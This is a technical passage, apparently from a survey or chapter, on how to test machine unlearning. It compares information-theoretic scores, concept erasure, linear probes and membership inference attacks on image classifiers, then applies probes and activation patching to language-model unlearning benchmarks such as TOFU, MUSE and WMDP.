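Now suppose 128 features hold random zeros and ones, different for each image. A standard cipher combines these with a secret key to produce another bit. The last feature holds that bit if the image is a frog and the opposite bit if it is an airplane.

If a network's features contain each image's label encrypted with a 128-bit key, anyone with the key can read every label without error. Without the key, a probe, k-NN or SVM will stay at chance on new images if the cipher is secure. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. There is no reason to think that ordinary training produces anything like this, but the example shows that a label could still be present even if every known decoder failed to read it.

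### Information that a decoder can use

Information theory separates what features contain from what a decoder can extract. The mutual information between features Z and a label Y is

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit. In the four-cluster and encrypted examples, the features determine the label, so the mutual information is the full bit.

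By the data-processing inequality, nothing that one computes from Z alone can contain more information about Y than Z does. A decoder's guess is such a computation, so a successful decoder proves that the information is there. For two equally common labels, an accuracy of a implies at least 1 − h(a) bits, where

h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

An accuracy of 90% implies that the features carry at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. The line that classified three of the four clusters correctly had 75% accuracy, which implies at least 0.19 bits. Those features actually carry one full bit, so a decoder's failure puts no upper limit on the information.

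Mutual information alone would make a poor test of unlearning. A network loses information about an image only if it gives different images the same or nearly the same features. The original model, the retrained model and even a network with random weights might therefore hold similar amounts of information, even though a decoder's accuracy differs greatly between them. On CIFAR-100, Cai and colleagues' linear probe recovered 75.5% of forgotten-class images from a retrained ResNet-18 but only 4.6% from one with random weights.

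Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition that reflects this difference. One first chooses a family V of allowed decoders, each of which turns features into probabilities for the labels. The usable information is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

Here H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average of −log p that any decoder in the family achieves, where p is the probability the decoder gives the correct label. H_V(Y) is the lowest average of −log p for decoders that ignore the features.

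If V is the set of all linear probes, H_V(Y | Z) is the cross-entropy loss of the best one. Suppose two labels are equally common, so guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and the best probe's loss on new images is 0.20. The features hold 0.49 nats of linearly usable information, or 0.71 bits. In the four-cluster example, the linearly usable information is zero, but a family that includes Gaussian-kernel decoders can use the whole bit. No family of practical decoders can extract more than a negligible amount of information from the encrypted label.

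Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through processing. If a later layer adds the product x₁x₂ as a third feature of the four clusters, the linearly usable information rises from zero to 1 bit. This is how Alain and Bengio's probes could do better at deeper layers. When two decoders disagree, each may correctly measure the information that its own family can use.

### The Information Difference Index

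*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* turns these ideas into a score that covers several layers. Let Y record whether an image belongs to the forget set, and let Z_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. The study adds up how much more information the unlearned model has than the retrained one:

ID(unlearned) = Σ_ℓ [I(Z_ℓ; Y) for the unlearned model − I(Z_ℓ; Y) for the retrained model]

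It then divides this by the same sum for the original model to get the Information Difference Index (IDI). The original model scores 1 and the retrained model scores 0. A negative score means the unlearned model holds less information about the forget set than the retrained one.

For example, suppose the estimates for two layers are 0.44 and 0.43 for the original model, 0.42 and 0.34 for the retrained model, and 0.43 and 0.38 for an unlearned model. Summed over both layers, the original model's estimates exceed the retrained model's by 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11, and the unlearned model's exceed the retrained model's by 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The IDI is 0.05/0.11, or about 0.45.

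Nobody can compute the mutual information exactly, so the study estimates it separately at each layer.

1. Freeze the network up to layer ℓ, and replace the later layers with fresh copies that have random weights.
2. Add a linear layer that turns the result into a vector f(z), and create two trainable vectors, g(0) for retained images and g(1) for forgotten ones.
3. Train all the new parts so that f(z) has a high dot product with the vector for the image's own label and a low one with the other.
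4. Take the value that this training reaches as the estimate.

For a batch of K images, the quantity to maximise is the average over k of

log [ e^(f(z_k)·g(y_k)) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^(f(z_k)·g(y_j))) ]

In general, this method gives a lower bound on the mutual information. If half the batch is forgotten images, this bound can get close to log 2, or 1 bit, when the features perfectly reveal the label, but can reach only zero when they reveal nothing about it.

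The table shows the IDI for a ResNet-18 after unlearning one CIFAR-10 class and a ResNet-50 after unlearning five ImageNet classes. The first row is the method that changes only the output layer. COLA, the study's own method, first pulls each retained class into a tight cluster, so that forgotten images collapse into those clusters. It then trains the whole network on the retain set.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
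|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SalUn | 0.936 | 0.343 |
| Random labels | 0.830 | 1.002 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.671 | 0.102 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 0.328 |
| Sparsity method | 0.293 | 0.239 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 0.517 |

On CIFAR-10, all of these methods misclassified at least 99.9% of the forget set, so forget accuracy could not distinguish them. Their ranking also changes between datasets. SCRUB is close to the retrained model on CIFAR-10 but halfway between the retrained and original models on ImageNet, while fine-tuning is closer to the retrained model on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

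The IDI is better understood as a measure of usable information than of mutual information. At each layer, the family V consists of the functions the remaining layers can learn, so the decoder gets shallower at later layers. The estimates also fall at later layers. The study interprets this as the expected loss of information, but the shrinking decoder probably contributes. A network with random weights scored −1.28 on CIFAR-10 and −2.96 on CIFAR-100, which the study attributes to a lack of residual information. But random layers don't necessarily destroy information, so the decoders more likely couldn't use what was there.

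Adding up layers can also hide differences, since an unlearned model with more information than the retrained model at one layer and less at another could score zero. When the original and retrained models hardly differ, the index divides by a number close to zero, so small estimation errors can change it a great deal. When they differ enough, the method is practical and takes under five minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, not counting the time to train the retrained model.

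### Erasing a concept from one kind of decoder

Concept erasure allows a more controlled test of how much the decoder matters. It edits feature vectors so that one kind of decoder can't recover a chosen label from them. Researchers can then check whether other kinds of decoder can still recover it.

An early example comes from attempts to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. One method removed the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) trained a Gaussian-kernel SVM on the edited vectors of 1,000 words that had leaned strongly male or female before the edit. On 4,000 other such words, it predicted the original leaning with about 89% accuracy, compared with 98% for the unedited vectors. Removing the gender direction had left words with similar stereotypes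 close together.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats on what is left until linear classifiers fail. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, reaches this point in one step by making the class means equal with the smallest possible change to the features. Once the means are equal, the convexity argument from the four clusters implies that no linear predictor of the concept can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for logistic loss or any other convex loss.

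The guarantee doesn't extend to decoders that use the spread of each class. Later work on erasure for kernel decoders found the same limit, since a different nonlinear decoder could still recover a concept that had been erased for one kernel. QLEACE, an extension of LEACE, equalises the covariances of the classes as well as their means.

Cai and colleagues applied LEACE and QLEACE to class unlearning. The table gives the share of forgotten-class images that a linear probe and a small neural network each recovered, averaged over 21 combinations of model and number of forgotten classes.

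| Features | Linear probe | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Retrained | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% |
| QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% |
| ERASE with stored class statistics | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The neural network decoder beats the linear probe by under three points on the original and retrained features, but by 48 points after LEACE. Because LEACE targets linear decoders, the linear probe's accuracy on the edited features is a bad guide to what other decoders can do. A tester who compared the decoders only on the original and retrained features might miss this and conclude that a linear probe is enough.

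LEACE's guarantee covers only the labels whose means the edit has made equal, so the linear probe's 22.8% after LEACE need not contradict it. Equalising the means of every class would also stop a linear probe from identifying the retained classes. If the edit equalised only the averages of the forgotten and retained groups, a probe with labels for all classes could still use the differences within each group, as in the example where all airplanes sit at the origin.

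QLEACE is much better at preventing decoders from identifying a class than at hiding that the class was forgotten. A neural network with two hidden layers could still separate forgotten from retained classes with an AUC of 0.832. The features had the same mean and covariance in each class, but their distributions evidently still differed in shape.

### Labelled images, fitting and layer

Decoders may also disagree because they were trained on different numbers of labelled images. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that attaching the original model's features to another network, with output weights of zero, leaves all of that network's scores unchanged. The best possible linear probe on the combined features is at least as good as the best one on the original features alone, because it can ignore the other network's features. But a probe fitted to a limited number of images may do worse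 on new images with the combined features, even though they contain more information, because the extra features give it more chances to fit noise.

Class means need fewer images, but they work better for some classes than for others. *Source-Free Class Relearning* compares a linear probe with PRA, an attack that rebuilds a class from the average features of a few examples. After unlearning with Boundary Shrink, the probe recovered 78% of one class and PRA 18%. For another class, the probe recovered 62% and PRA 76%. PRA did better on six of the ten classes, but its average was lower, at 48% against 54%. There were apparently only 50 test images per class, so the smaller differences could be noise, but the 60-point gap on the first class is too large for that.

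Fitting affects the scores of linear probes more than those of class-centre rules. On retrained CIFAR-10 models, Yong and colleagues' probe scored 45.1%, Gao and colleagues' scored 77.4%, and a logistic regression in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* scored 91.8%. The class-centre rule in *Gradient Concentration* scored 41.5% with only five images of the forgotten class, close to Gao and colleagues' result for that rule. The three groups trained their networks differently, but the similarity of the two class-centre results suggests that probe settings explain a good part of the range in probe scores.

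Disagreements also depend on which layers an unlearning method changes. Yong and colleagues compared features at four depths. At the first three, even the original model closely resembled a retrained one, with a similarity of about 0.9. Unlearning methods differed mainly at the last layer before the output.

*Gradient Concentration* tested the effect of location directly by running SalUn on CIFAR-100 in two ways. The first was the usual training, which mostly changes the late layers. The second was the same training with the last block and the output layer frozen, so that only earlier layers could change. Both versions reduced forget accuracy to between 0 and 4%.

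| Model | Linear probe | Centre from five images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not given | 67.9% |
| Retrained | 87.4% | 25.4% |
| SalUn | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Early layers only | 92.2% | 59.0% |

The probe recovered the class equally well from both unlearned models, and better than from the retrained one. These scores are far above the networks' ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was below 75% on the retained classes, so the probe may have been biased towards the forgotten class or trained on some of the images used to score it. Even so, its results clearly differ from those of the centre rule. A tester using only the five-image centre would conclude that SalUn matched retraining almost exactly and that the early-layer version had largely failed.

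## Why class probes and membership attacks disagree about the same model

A class probe and a membership attack measure different things, so they can give opposite results on one network even if both work perfectly.

Suppose the owner of a CIFAR-10 classifier has to delete 200 of the 5,000 dog photographs, chosen at random. A model retrained with the other 4,800 still learns what dogs look like, so a linear probe should recognise new dogs about as well as before. The retrained model was trained on neither the 200 deleted photographs nor the dogs in the test set, so no attack can distinguish the two groups with better than 50% accuracy. Perfect forgetting here means a high probe score and chance-level attack accuracy. An unlearning method that lowered the probe score would be removing a class the owner wants to keep.

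The other combinations are possible too.

| Probe on new dogs | Attack on the 200 photographs | A network that gives this result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Above chance | The original model, if it memorised details of its training images |
| High | At chance | A model retrained without the 200 photographs |
| Low | Above chance | A network trained on all 50,000 images with shuffled labels |
| Low | At chance | A network with random weights |

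A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising which image has which label. It becomes confident about the arbitrary labels of its training images but not about those of new images, so a membership attack succeeds easily. But this training does little to group images of dogs together, so a class probe should be far less accurate than on the original model. The probe can still recover some class information, since even random features carry some.

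### One image's influence on itself and on others

Triantafillou and colleagues describe the difference using a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For a training image i, it is

Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

where the probabilities are over many training runs. If 96% of networks trained with a typical dog photograph label it correctly, and 95% of those trained without it do too, the score is 0.01. For a dog in a costume, the figures might be 98% and 30%, which gives 0.68. Cross-influence is the same difference measured on another image j, so it shows how much training on i helps with j.

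Membership attacks work best on images whose inclusion in training strongly changes the model's output on those same images, like the dog in the costume. A class probe depends on cross-influence, the effect of training images on the model's output for other images. This effect is tiny for any one typical dog but large for all 5,000 together.

The memorisation score counts only right and wrong answers. A network may label a photo of a dog correctly whether or not it trained on that photo, but more confidently if it did, so a membership attack can sometimes detect an image with a memorisation score of zero.

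### Seven methods under both tests

Yong and colleagues ran both a probe and a membership attack on the same ResNet-18 networks, which had been made to unlearn CIFAR-10's airplanes by seven methods. Two of the methods, POUR-P and POUR-D, are designed to change the features. POUR-P applies a projection to the last layer before the output, while POUR-D trains the network further. The similarity column gives the CKA between each network's features for the forget set and those of ten retrained models.

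| Model | Output: forget accuracy | Output: retain accuracy | Probe: forget accuracy | Membership score | Similarity to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 81.1% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 98.7% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 99.0% | 46.0% | 40.2% | 0.517 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 84.3% | 49.4% | 22.1% | 0.443 |
| UNSIR | 0.0% | 27.6% | 54.2% | 20.1% | 0.017 |
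| SSD | 0.0% | 97.4% | 70.2% | 4.9% | 0.603 |
| POUR-D | 0.0% | 96.9% | 70.2% | 11.0% | 0.630 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0% | 97.9% | 74.7% | 4.2% | 0.087 |
| POUR-P | 0.0% | 98.4% | 83.4% | 10.8% | 0.627 |

Yong and colleagues treat lower scores as better for both the probe and the membership attack. By that standard, the two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite order. SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR are the best three by the probe and the worst three by the attack. Amnesiac has the best membership score, but the probe recovers three quarters of the airplanes.

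Measuring distance from the retrained model instead removes much of the conflict. SCRUB, Boundary Shrink and UNSIR are within 9 points of the retrained model on the probe and 14 on the attack, while the other four methods are at least 25 points away on the probe and 15 on the attack. But UNSIR classifies only 27.6% of the retained images correctly, and Boundary Shrink has lost 14 points of retain accuracy. These two methods' scores probably reflect general damage that happens to put them near the retrained model.

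Amnesiac's two results may have the same cause. If the method trains airplanes on random labels from the nine wrong classes, the output with the lowest average loss gives each of those classes a probability of about 11%. A retrained model instead confidently mistakes many airplanes for birds or ships. If the membership score is the share of the forget set that the attack labels as members, such flat predictions would lower it well below the retrained model's 26.3%. But to give flat predictions for airplanes and confident ones for everything else, the network has to keep airplane features separate from those of other classes, which makes them easy for a probe to find.

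A two-dimensional map of the features fits this explanation. Airplane images still form a distinct cluster after Amnesiac, SSD and both POUR methods, but are more spread out after SCRUB. Such maps can distort distances, so this is only weak support.

SCRUB shows the opposite mismatch. Its probe score is within a point of the retrained model's, but its membership score is 14 points higher. If the membership score is a share of the forget set, the attack labels about 700 more airplanes as training images than it would after retraining. The probe match may be specific to this experiment, since SCRUB left output forget accuracy at 67.8% when Yong and colleagues used it on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

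### What feature similarity adds

CKA compares how two networks arrange the same images relative to one another. If X and Y hold the two networks' features, with one row per image and each column centred on zero, then

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two images' features. Suppose there are three images and each network has a single feature. One network gives the images the values 1, 1 and −2, which groups the first two together, and the other gives them 1, −2 and 1, which groups the first and third. The CKA is (1 − 2 − 2)² / (6 × 6) = 0.25. It would be 1 if both networks grouped the images the same way.

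The probe measures whether airplanes are separate from other classes, while CKA on the forget set compares airplanes only with other airplanes. So SCRUB can match retraining on the probe even though its CKA, at 0.517, is lower than the original model's.

POUR-P has the highest probe score of the seven methods and nearly the highest CKA. Yong and colleagues split the features into two parts and found that POUR-P's similarity to the retrained model was unusually low along the direction in which retraining moves the average airplane, and unusually high in the other directions. A single direction has little effect on the overall CKA but can be enough for a probe to separate a class.

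The study also compares the direction in which each set's average features moved from the original model. Retraining and SCRUB moved the average airplane features in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.925), but moved the average retained-image features in partly opposite directions (−0.280). The positive cosines are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because two networks whose averages ended up in unrelated places could still score about 0.5 if they started from the same point. Another retrained model scored only 0.543 on retained images. SCRUB's negative cosine is harder to explain by the shared starting point.

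### Attacks on features

Most membership attacks use only a network's outputs, which can't carry more information about membership than the features that produce them. For example, the shift in Yong and colleagues' theorem changes the features of forget-set images but not their output scores, so an attack on the features could identify every forgotten image even though an attack on the outputs can't detect the shift.

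In *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about losses and weights, then attack the features directly. They adapt protocols from Kurmanji and colleagues and from Jia and colleagues, replacing the output-based classifier with k-NN on the last layer before the output.

Their main test of these attacks is close to the dog example. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and unlearned ten images of class 5, which is "dog" in the dataset's standard order. Their own method, SURE, came closest to the retrained model's attack results. It trains a small classifier to tell the forget set's features from those of unseen images, and changes the network so that this classifier fails. Methods whose weights were closer to the retrained model's also tended to resist the attacks better.

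SURE had an advantage, since its training objective closely resembles the attack. The experiment also covers only 50 forgotten images, ten in each of five runs, so the share that an attack identifies has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. The study reports the absolute gap from the retrained model, which doesn't show whether a method left too much of a trace or overshot.

Attacks on models that have unlearned nothing show how much internal access can help. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses a network's internal activations to construct a new image for each example, then runs an existing membership attack on that image. This raised the attack's AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88, with the strongest leakage in deeper layers. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) also reports that deeper layers typically give stronger membership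 signals. Class probes usually work best in deeper layers too, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why the two tests disagree.

More information in the features doesn't guarantee a better attack. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (2026) tested networks trained on heart recordings. For one network that learned by filling in hidden parts of a recording, a k-NN attack on the features identified 57.1% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. An attack that used only the network's reconstruction error identified 66.7%. Reconstruction error depends on the recording as well as the features, and k-NN may have missed information in the features.

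The k-NN attack was perfect on the smallest datasets for two networks trained by contrasting recordings with one another. But the non-members came from different datasets, so the attack could have succeeded by recognising which dataset a recording came from.

### How a retrained model treats a missing class

A network trained without automobiles usually classifies them as trucks, rather than assigning them to the other nine classes at random. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, use this tendency in their class membership inference attack, which tests whether an unlearned model behaves like one that was never trained on the class.

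1. Retrain three networks without automobiles.
2. For each remaining class, fit a classifier that uses only the network's score for that class, and separates test images of the class from those of the other remaining classes.
3. Apply these classifiers to test images of automobiles. The class that accepts the largest share is the nearest neighbour, here "truck".
4. Fit the truck classifier again on the unlearned model's scores, and compare the share of automobiles it accepts with the share on the retrained models.

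*Unlearning via Sparse Representations* (2023) describes an earlier attack of the same name, which also tests whether a model was ever trained on a class. Its defence is to stop unlearning when the loss on the forgotten class is similar to the loss on a class that was never in the training data. This avoids retraining, but classes may differ in how easily they are mistaken for the remaining ones.

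The retrained models classified 90.1% of automobiles as trucks. The share was 35.2% after training on random labels, 9.7% after SCRUB and 6.5% after SalUn. Random labels teach a network to choose "truck" for an automobile no more often than "frog", so a low share is unsurprising.

The next table gives averages over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. For the ordinary membership attack, a higher score means the model has forgotten more, and the original model scores about 0%. The last column gives the accuracy of a version of U-LiRA, where 50% is ideal.

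| Model | Ordinary attack | Class attack | U-LiRA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 95.3% | not given |
| Fine-tuning | 96.5% | 84.8% | 72.6% |
| SVD | 97.2% | 67.2% | 79.3% |
| Random labels | 95.0% | 49.2% | 96.8% |
| Sparsity method | 100% | 14.2% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 85.0% | 10.2% | 71.9% |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 9.6% | 97.5% |
| TREW | 97.7% | 95.8% | 71.1% |

The sparsity method gets a perfect score on the ordinary attack but is 81 points away from retraining on the class attack. The U-LiRA results differ again, with SCRUB doing almost as well as TREW, the researchers' own method. In this version of U-LiRA, the attacker guesses whether a prediction comes from an unlearned or a retrained model, so the test is more like Naderloui and colleagues' efficacy test than an attack on single images. U-LiRA normally uses only the probability of the correct class, which would explain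 why it misses how a network divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

TREW trains the network to imitate that division. It removes the forgotten class from the original model's probabilities and rescales the others to add up to 1. It then multiplies each by exp(βs), where s is the class's similarity to the forgotten one, and rescales again. Suppose the original model gives an automobile image 90% for "automobile", 6% for "truck" and 4% for the other classes combined. Removing "automobile" and rescaling gives "truck" 60%. If s is 0.3 for trucks and 0.1 for the other classes, β = 10 raises this to 92%.

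With β = 0, which leaves out the similarity step, the class attack's score for automobiles was 47.2%. The targets are then exactly the probabilities left after deleting the automobile row from the output layer, so deleting that row might beat random labels, SCRUB and SalUn on this test. Deleting it changes no features and leaves the probe score as high as before, so the class attack isn't a substitute for a probe.

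The retrained models scored 90.1%. The score at β = 15 (87.8%) was closer to this than the score at β = 20 (98.6%), though the researchers describe the β = 20 result as even stronger robustness.

### Do membership attacks matter when a whole class goes?

Gao and colleagues call membership attacks "not a relevant metric" for class forgetting, because they want to know whether someone could retrieve the class. They cite Kurmanji and colleagues in support, but Kurmanji and colleagues argue that what counts as forgetting depends on the application. An owner removing a bias wants as many errors on the forget set as possible, while one protecting privacy wants only as many as a retrained model would make. Privacy can matter for whole classes too, for example in a face recogniser where each class is one person.

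The results mostly support Gao and colleagues on the question they ask. A tester could not tell from Amnesiac's membership score of 4.2% that a probe can recover 74.7% of the airplanes, and the ordinary attack in the ten-class experiment gives similar scores to methods that differ greatly in other ways. A tester who wants to know whether the class is recoverable should use decoders.

Attacks can detect differences from retraining that a class probe misses. SCRUB matched the retrained model on Yong and colleagues' probe but not on the membership score. The class attack also found a large difference between SCRUB and retraining, in networks that another group had trained. Someone who wants to hide that a class was removed would need to know about both kinds of test.

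None of these results shows whether a network remembers particular photographs from the removed class. To find out, a tester could run a membership attack that tries to distinguish the 5,000 airplane photographs in the forget set from new ones, using the network's features as well as its outputs. If both groups come from the same source, the attack should do no better than chance on a retrained model, even though a probe correctly classifies many of the airplanes.

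## Probes and membership attacks on language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Its output layer has one row for each token in its vocabulary, or about 128,000 rows in the Llama 3 models. No row stands for a fact such as an author's birthplace, so a tester can't refit a "birthplace" row the way a linear probe refits an image classifier's airplane row. The tester first has to decide which output counts as evidence that the model encodes the fact, such as writing the right city or picking it from four options.

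A language model also has many more feature vectors to choose from. It computes one for every token at every layer, so a 16-layer model produces 320 vectors for a 20-token question, and any of them might hold the answer.

The same fact also often appears in several documents. If an owner deletes one news report of a wedding, the model may still have learned the date from other reports, so recovering the date with a probe is not evidence that the deleted report left a trace.

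Repeating a large model's pretraining for every deletion request is impractical, so most benchmarks add the forget set through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) brought three widely used benchmarks into one framework. TOFU fine-tunes a model on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and MUSE uses news articles and books. For both, the tester can make a retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the forget set. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It tests existing models that learned this knowledge in pretraining, so it has no retrained model to compare them with.

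### Building a probe for a fact

A model uses its features at one position to predict the next token, so the natural place to probe is the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Testers usually fit a separate probe at each layer, because an answer may be readable halfway through the network but not at the end. The labels can be the letters A to D or, if the model reads one statement at a time, "true" and "false". Chance accuracy is 25% for four options and 50% for true or false if the correct answers are evenly spread.

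The split between training and test questions needs the most care, because a probe can learn a fact from its own training set. Suppose the probe trains on "Where was Santino Lucarelli born?" with the answer "Turin", and is then tested on a question about Lucarelli's home city. Even if the model was never trained on text about Lucarelli, its features encode the name, so the probe can learn to connect that name with Turin. All questions about one person should therefore go in either the training set or the test set. The probe then has to rely on something that different facts share, such as a direction in the features that separates true statements from false ones.

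*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter split. It uses sequences from an artificial grammar in which several rules can expand the same symbol, and the model is supposed to forget some of these rules. The probe is trained to identify symbols in sequences generated with only the kept rules, then tested on sequences where a deleted rule expands the symbol it must identify. The probe therefore can't succeed by learning the deleted rules from its own training set, but failure is ambiguous because the model might still represent those rules in a different way from the kept ones.

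### The first tests, in 2024

The paper that introduced WMDP also introduced RMU, an unlearning method that pushes the model's features for hazardous text towards a random direction. According to *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), RMU's developers attached linear probes to the intermediate layers and measured the probes' multiple-choice accuracy. RMU did well on this test, but Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a method can pass it just by disturbing the ranking of a few answer tokens at a single position.

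*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) examined a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On easy questions, probes did about as well on the unlearned model as on the original. On hard questions, the gap was noticeable but fairly small.

On both sets of questions, the probes were also more accurate than the answers of the original Llama-2, which had not undergone unlearning. A probe can therefore be more accurate than a model's output for reasons unrelated to unlearning. The original model's probe score is the fairer comparison, and a retrained model's probe score would be better still.

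The study also tested probes trained without labels, which look for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. These probes can't learn facts from labelled answers, but they were unstable. At some layers of the unlearned model, they were much less accurate than the model's own answers, perhaps because they had found some other property that also flips under negation.

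### Newer probe results

*Suppression is not Deletion*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference, tests models that write code. Software libraries deprecate old functions, and a model's owner may want it to stop suggesting them. The study applied four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, to models with about 7 billion parameters. Linear probes could tell deprecated code from current code at every unlearned checkpoint, about as well as in the original model. A little fine-tuning also brought the old suggestions back in two model families and for two libraries.

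The fine-tuning result is the more convincing of the two. Deprecated and current code usually contain different function names, and any model that reads code has to represent those names. A probe could therefore learn from its labels which names are out of date. Testing the probe on functions absent from its training set would help rule this out, as would running it on a model that had never seen the library.

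The SVELA shared task, part of the EVALITA 2026 campaign for Italian language technology, asked teams to decide whether a Llama 3 model had kept its knowledge of a fictional person, had unlearned it or had never had any. In *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026) averaged the features from the last four layers over all the tokens of a question and gave them to a small neural network. They kept each person's 20 questions on the same side of the data split so that the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising names.

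The classifier's score was macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the retained, forgotten and unseen groups. F1 combines the share of a group that the classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that group that are right. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.307 to 0.324 across five unlearning methods and two model sizes. About 65% of the labelled examples were retained, 13% forgotten and 22% unseen. A classifier that ignored the features and guessed in those proportions would get F1 scores of about 0.65, 0.13 and 0.22, for a macro-F1 of 0.33.

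Yassine and colleagues found retained people easiest to identify, with F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.68, and suggest that unlearning had made forgotten people look like unseen ones. But guessing would give the same scores if the test data had the same mix. The classifier apparently couldn't separate people the model knew from people it had never seen, so its failure on forgotten people can't be used to judge unlearning. Retained examples are much easier to identify in image data. Fu and colleagues note that an earlier three-way attack readily identified them from the unlearned model's outputs and confused only the forgotten and unseen ones.

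### Probes that write out the answer

Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice probe with one that generates text. At each layer, they trained a new copy of the model's output layer on 80% of the forget-set questions and answers, then had it answer the other 20% of the questions. On TOFU, almost every unlearning method leaked more through these probes than through the model's own output. On WMDP, RMU had looked best in the multiple-choice test because its accuracy was lowest, at 31.2% compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two other methods, but the probe recovered more from the RMU model than from the other two.

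The experiments lack a control probe on a retrained model, so it is hard to tell how much the probes learned from the answers they were trained on. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If the split was by question, about 16 of each author's 20 questions were in the probe's training set. The paper calls the probe lightweight, but an output layer for its 1-billion-parameter Llama model has about 260 million weights.

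One of their examples shows that a probe could also succeed by recovering an answer the model inferred from other data. Asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, three unlearned models gave wrong years, but probes at layer 28 recovered the right one, 2005. Newspapers widely reported the couple's civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the deleted article could have guessed the year from that coverage.

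The verbatim test on MUSE has a similar problem. The model continues a forgotten article from its opening, and the score measures how much of the wording matches the original. Three unlearned models scored between 0 and 0.3 out of 100. Any fluent continuation would share some common words with the original, so these models were probably producing nonsense. A probe trained on 80 news articles could therefore raise the score just by restoring fluent English.

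Dorna and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment on the same size of model and the same TOFU forget set. Their probe was an output layer trained only on the retain set and applied to layer 11 of 16. Training this way keeps the probe from learning the forgotten answers, which is a risk when training on the forget set, but it can also leave the probe too weak to find them. This probe did badly on everything, and the researchers left it out of their main comparison.

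Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that features can carry information that barely affects the output, as Yong and colleagues did for images. But a language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than features, so every direction in feature space usually has some effect on the output. The theorem therefore also covers directions to which the output layer is only slightly sensitive, and it bounds the information leaked through the output by the square of that sensitivity.

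A small controlled experiment in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) provides the clearest case of a model still encoding information it no longer outputs. An edit stopped the model from producing a secret, but a probe could still read the secret with a score of 1.000. After one step of training on the secret, the model produced it again. This recovery is weaker evidence than the probe result, because training on a secret also teaches it, and even the unedited model took two steps to reach the study's threshold.

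### Using the original model as the decoder

A tester can avoid training a probe by using the original model to decode the unlearned model's features. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) do this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

1. Run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace its features at the positions that predict the answer with those of a retrained model. Let the remaining layers run, and record how far the log-probability falls.
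3. Do the same with the unlearned model's features.
4. Divide the fall in step 3 by the fall in step 2, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.
5. Average over the layers where the retrained features made a difference, giving more weight to those where the difference was larger.

A score of 1 means the unlearned features are as unhelpful as the retrained ones, and 0 means the knowledge is intact. For one TOFU question with the answer "historical fiction", the retrained features lowered the log-probability by 1.299 at layer 13. The unlearned features lowered it by 0.299, so the ratio at that layer was 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209.

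The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer directly to intermediate features, gave 0.801 for the same example, suggesting that the fact was mostly gone. Lee, Kim and Jo think unlearning shifted the features into a form that the output layer can't decode but the original model's later layers still can.

The original model can already produce the answers, which could bias the test. Step 2 accounts for this by measuring how much the original model can supply by itself when it gets features from a model that was never trained on the fact. As a check, the researchers scored models trained on only part of the forget set. A 1-billion-parameter model trained without half of it scored 0.496.

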